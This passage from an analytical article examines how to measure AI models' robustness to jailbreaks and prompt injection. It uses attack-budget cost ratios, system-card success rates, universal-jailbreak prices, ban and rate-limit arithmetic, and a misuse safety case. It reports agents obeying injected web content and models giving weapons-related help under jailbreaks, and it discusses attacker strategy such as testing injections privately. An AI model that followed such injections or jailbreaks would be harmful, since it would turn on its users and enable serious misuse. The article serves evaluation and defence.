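Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, offer a possible explanation for the poor results on harmful requests. In four open-weight models, they could use the model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict fairly accurately whether it would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.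 The study didn't test jailbreaks, but it suggests that extra reasoning often comes after the model has decided whether to refuse.

### When a cost ratio amounts to security

The table starts with a hypothetical defense that costs $1 million and takes $100 to break at some chosen success rate. It shows how the attacker's cost grows if each doubling of the defense budget multiplies that cost by 4, 2 or 1.4, which correspond to slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5.

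| Defender spends | Attacker's cost, ×4 | Attacker's cost, ×2 | Attacker's cost, ×1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $2 million | $400 | $200 | $141 |
| $32 million | $102,400 | $3,200 | $566 |
| $1.02 billion | $105 million | $102,400 | $3,200 |

Even with the fourfold ratio, the attacker still pays less than the defender in the last row. The two costs become equal only at $10 billion. But a defender doesn't need equality. An attacker who weighs cost against gain will give up once the attack costs more than it is worth. If a success is worth $V$ to the attacker, and the original defense costs $D_0$ and takes $A_0$ to break, the defender needs to spend

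$$D=D_0\left(\frac{V}{A_0}\right)^{1/e}.$$

For an attack worth $100,000, this comes to about $32 million with the fourfold ratio, $1 billion with the twofold ratio and $1 trillion with the lowest. A fourfold ratio can therefore give practical security against this attacker if the defender can afford $32 million. The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured for fixed model sizes are below 1, which is worse for the defender than the twofold ratio.

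The calculation has to use the cheapest attack available. If a template attack also starts at $100 but its cost grows by only 10% each time the defender's spending doubles, it costs $161 when the defender has spent $32 million, and the $102,400 attack is irrelevant. Reuse also lowers the cost per attacker. If 1,000 people share a $102,400 jailbreak, it costs them about $102 each. Some attackers, such as governments, may be willing to pay far more than an ordinary criminal could earn.

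A developer pays for adversarial training once per model but pays for extra reasoning on every request, including harmless ones. At a billion requests a day, an extra cent per request costs $10 million a day. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning when the stakes are high, which would limit the expense. Longer reasoning also often improves answers to ordinary requests.

A better attack can also lower the whole contour. If a new method cuts the attacker's cost to a hundredth, the defender must spend 10 times as much to restore the previous cost at the fourfold ratio, 100 times at the twofold ratio and 10,000 times at the lowest ratio.

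## What published figures support

Developers and evaluators rarely publish a whole attack budget curve. They usually give the success rate at one to three budgets, often in a system card, a report on testing that the developer releases with the model.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt-injection tests at 1 and 200 attempts. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attack over the 200 attempts. The model wrote code in one setting and operated a computer through the screen in the other. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before acting. The safeguards are classifiers that look for injected instructions and warn the model.

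| Setting | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

If every computer-use attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would pass 85% by the tenth attempt and reach almost 100% long before the 200th. An attacker that learns should do even better. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so the attacker's goals differ greatly in difficulty, and the attacker failed to achieve about a fifth of them in all 200 attempts.

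The 200-attempt figures for computer use are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. Shade would then have achieved 11 of them without safeguards and 8 with them. With so few goals, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92% without safeguards and from 33% to 79% with them. The safeguards probably help, because they lowered the rate for all three Claude models in the test, with and without extended thinking, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The figures still show that a persistent attacker can achieve many such goals despite the safeguards. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test used simplified scenarios in which the model could always find the injected text.

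The coding figures are consistent with a test of 40 goals. If there were 40, zero successes against Opus 4.6 would still allow a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar goals, by the calculation for flat curves. Shade achieved 70% of the coding goals against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the attack can work in this setting. These results support the claim that Opus 4.6 resists this attacker much better than Sonnet 4.5 does, but not the claim that it is immune to prompt injection when coding.

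### When the test changes

The same system card shows that a 0% attack success rate can be weak evidence of robustness. An earlier version of Shade had a 0% success rate against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in computer use with extended thinking. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version, and the success rate at 200 attempts rose to 78.6% against both models.

Browser tests changed just as much. In the Opus 4.6 card, an attacker with 10 attempts per scenario succeeded in 2% to 3% of 389 scenarios without safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives 80.4% for Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 0.68% for Mythos Preview. The newer test shows a more than hundredfold difference between the models, while comparing the old figure for Opus 4.6 with the new one for Mythos Preview would suggest only a modest improvement. Success rates from different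 system cards are comparable only if the test stayed the same.

The success rate for coding attacks also did not stay at zero. Digital Applied's (2026) review of the Claude Fable 5 system card reports a success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 under adaptive coding attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. One success on 40 goals would be 2.5%, so the newer test must have used more scenarios or counted the share of attempts that succeeded.

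Changes to a benchmark's attacks or grading can change a model's reported attack success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63% at 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The reported rate is close to this at 10 attempts but far below it at 100, so the differences between scenarios become obvious only at the largest budget. The Opus 4.6 system card puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts on what appears to be the same benchmark. By then, Anthropic had dropped the attacks in which the user is the attacker and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, so the drop from 63% to 16.5% is not evidence that the model became safer.

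### Newer models

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Even against the same attacker, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The drop is evidence of improvement against the benchmark's attacks, but little evidence of how the risk is spread across scenarios. For example, if every attempt in every scenario had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate after 15 attempts would be about 3%, which is not far from the reported 2.0%.

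Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. A ranking like this doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If 97.13% is a one-attempt figure, 2.87% of single attempts succeed. After 100 independent attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios broken at least once could be 2.87%, if a few scenarios always break and the rest never do, or about 95%, if every scenario is equally vulnerable. A second point on the attack budget curve would narrow this range considerably.

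OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal further progress. OpenAI therefore trained a stronger automated attacker. Google's newest models raise the same problem. The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one in which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other benchmarks recorded no successful attacks on this model at least partly because their attacks were limited.

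Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares developers on the same tests. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The models in the table date from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures support a ranking for attackers who try once. Curves can cross, so the ranking may not hold for attackers who try a hundred times.

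Gray Swan also reports figures from public red-teaming of 26 models. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model, but 26% of the 4,508 participants broke a model at least once. The models therefore appear much more secure when success is measured per message than per participant.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, from July 2026, lists the price of a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the requests in a harmful domain. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The testers built 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They screened the combinations on small samples and used all 72 requests in a domain only for combinations that passed.

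| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The results for Grok and Gemini are strong evidence of weakness because the testers found working jailbreaks. The exact prices are less certain. The figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini come from the simpler measure, which counts near-duplicates separately. With its more careful measure, the *AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

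FAR.AI writes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations passed the 75% bar in any domain. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would not have counted. In a hand-labeled sample, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the true successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The sample contained no true successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

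The figure of over $14,000 comes from the $3/n$ rule. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then at most about 0.3% of all such combinations are, with 95% confidence. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still be universal. The technical report gives the same bound of $14,200 for every model and domain where the test found no universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. It is therefore better to read the figure as a limit of the test than as the cost of jailbreaking each model.

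The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. It found no universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours. "Held" therefore supports only a claim of resistance to combinations of known, fixed techniques. The announcement describes the result as "not a certificate of safety".

### From a budget to a claim about deployment

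To turn a budget into a claim about real attackers, an evaluator has to consider what limits them in practice. Under a rate limit of 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account but one day on 100 accounts. The protection a rate limit provides therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Account bans limit the number of attempts directly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

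$$q=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $d$ is 1%, $q$ is about 9%. Without bans, 1,000 attempts would succeed 63% of the time, so the bans help a lot against one person with one account. But if 50 people try independently, at least one succeeds 99% of the time, and that person can share the jailbreak.

Detection and patching determine how long a shared jailbreak remains useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Without a report, the company has to notice the misuse itself. A search of usage records, like the one Anthropic made after the claims about Fable 5, can find only misuse that the company's monitoring recognizes.

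Banning suspicious accounts may come too late to stop prompt injection, because an attacker can test injections on a private copy of the same agent and then publish one that works. The Opus 4.6 card points out that a single injection on a public web page can affect every agent that reads the page. If an injection works 0.1% of the time and 100,000 agents read it, about 100 of them will follow it.

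Attackers can also choose their target. Someone who wants help with explosives from any model needs only enough budget to break the weakest suitable one, so Fable 5's resistance does little to stop that person while Grok 4.5 is available.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could connect red-team effort to expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper's example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

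The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. An answer as helpful as an unprotected model's counts as 1, and a less helpful answer can count as a fraction.

Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could use it on every request before the next daily update, so the developer also updates the safeguards once a red-teamer has obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

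The next step is to estimate the harm. If $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from each success, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$, the expected annual harm is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The safeguards affect $p(t)$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days with an unprotected model. Evading the safeguards adds $E(r)$ days, which the developer estimates from the red-team curves:

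$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year, and an attacker who gets all the needed answers succeeds 20% of the time. Getting those answers from an unprotected model takes 10 weeks, and 30% of attackers persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year. If the safeguards add 10 weeks and only 5% of attackers persist for 20 weeks, the expected number falls to 0.1. The developer then subtracts the successes expected without any AI assistant to find how much risk the model adds.

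Red-teaming continues after release, and the developer commits to correcting a dangerous rise in risk within one month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. The researchers call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be too slow for harms that need only a few answers or a few days.

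A serious objection is that the mapping from effort to harm rests on guesses about attackers. Nobody has good data on how many people will try or how long they will persist. In the example above, if 15% of attackers persist for 20 weeks instead of 5%, the expected number of successes triples, even with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

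They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that developers can choose cautious values, for example by using red-teamers who are more skilled than the attackers they represent. Too much caution is also a problem, because false warnings would burden companies and might lead people to ignore real ones. The reply is convincing insofar as any decision to release an AI model already involves guesses about attackers, and the calculation makes them explicit. But making them explicit doesn't make the resulting number accurate. A safety case of this kind is much stronger if the risk stays below the threshold across the whole range of plausible guesses.

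### What a published curve should state

The problems with the published figures suggest a minimum that every curve should come with:

- **The defense.** The model version, its reasoning setting, the safeguards in use and how often they interfere with harmless use. In the Opus 4.6 card, updated browser safeguards let attacks succeed in 0.77% of scenarios instead of 0.26%, but produced 15 times fewer false alarms.
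- **The attack.** Whether it is static or adaptive, what feedback it receives, what it knows about the defense, and whether it has changed since the last report.
- **The budget.** Its unit, the largest amount tested, and any work it leaves out, such as developing the attack.
- **Several points on the curve.** At least the smallest and largest budgets and one in between, with a statement of whether the percentages count requests or attempts.
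- **The sample.** The number of requests and attempts, with a margin of error.
- **The judge.** The definition of success, the judge's error rates, and the results of a hand check on late successes and unflagged responses.
- **A comparison.** The same attack's results on a model without the defense or on one known to be weak.
- **The number of distinct attacks.** Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be the same one repeated.
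- **The severity of the successes.** Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.
- **The unbroken cases.** How many there were and how much the attacker spent on each before stopping, recorded as "not broken within this budget".
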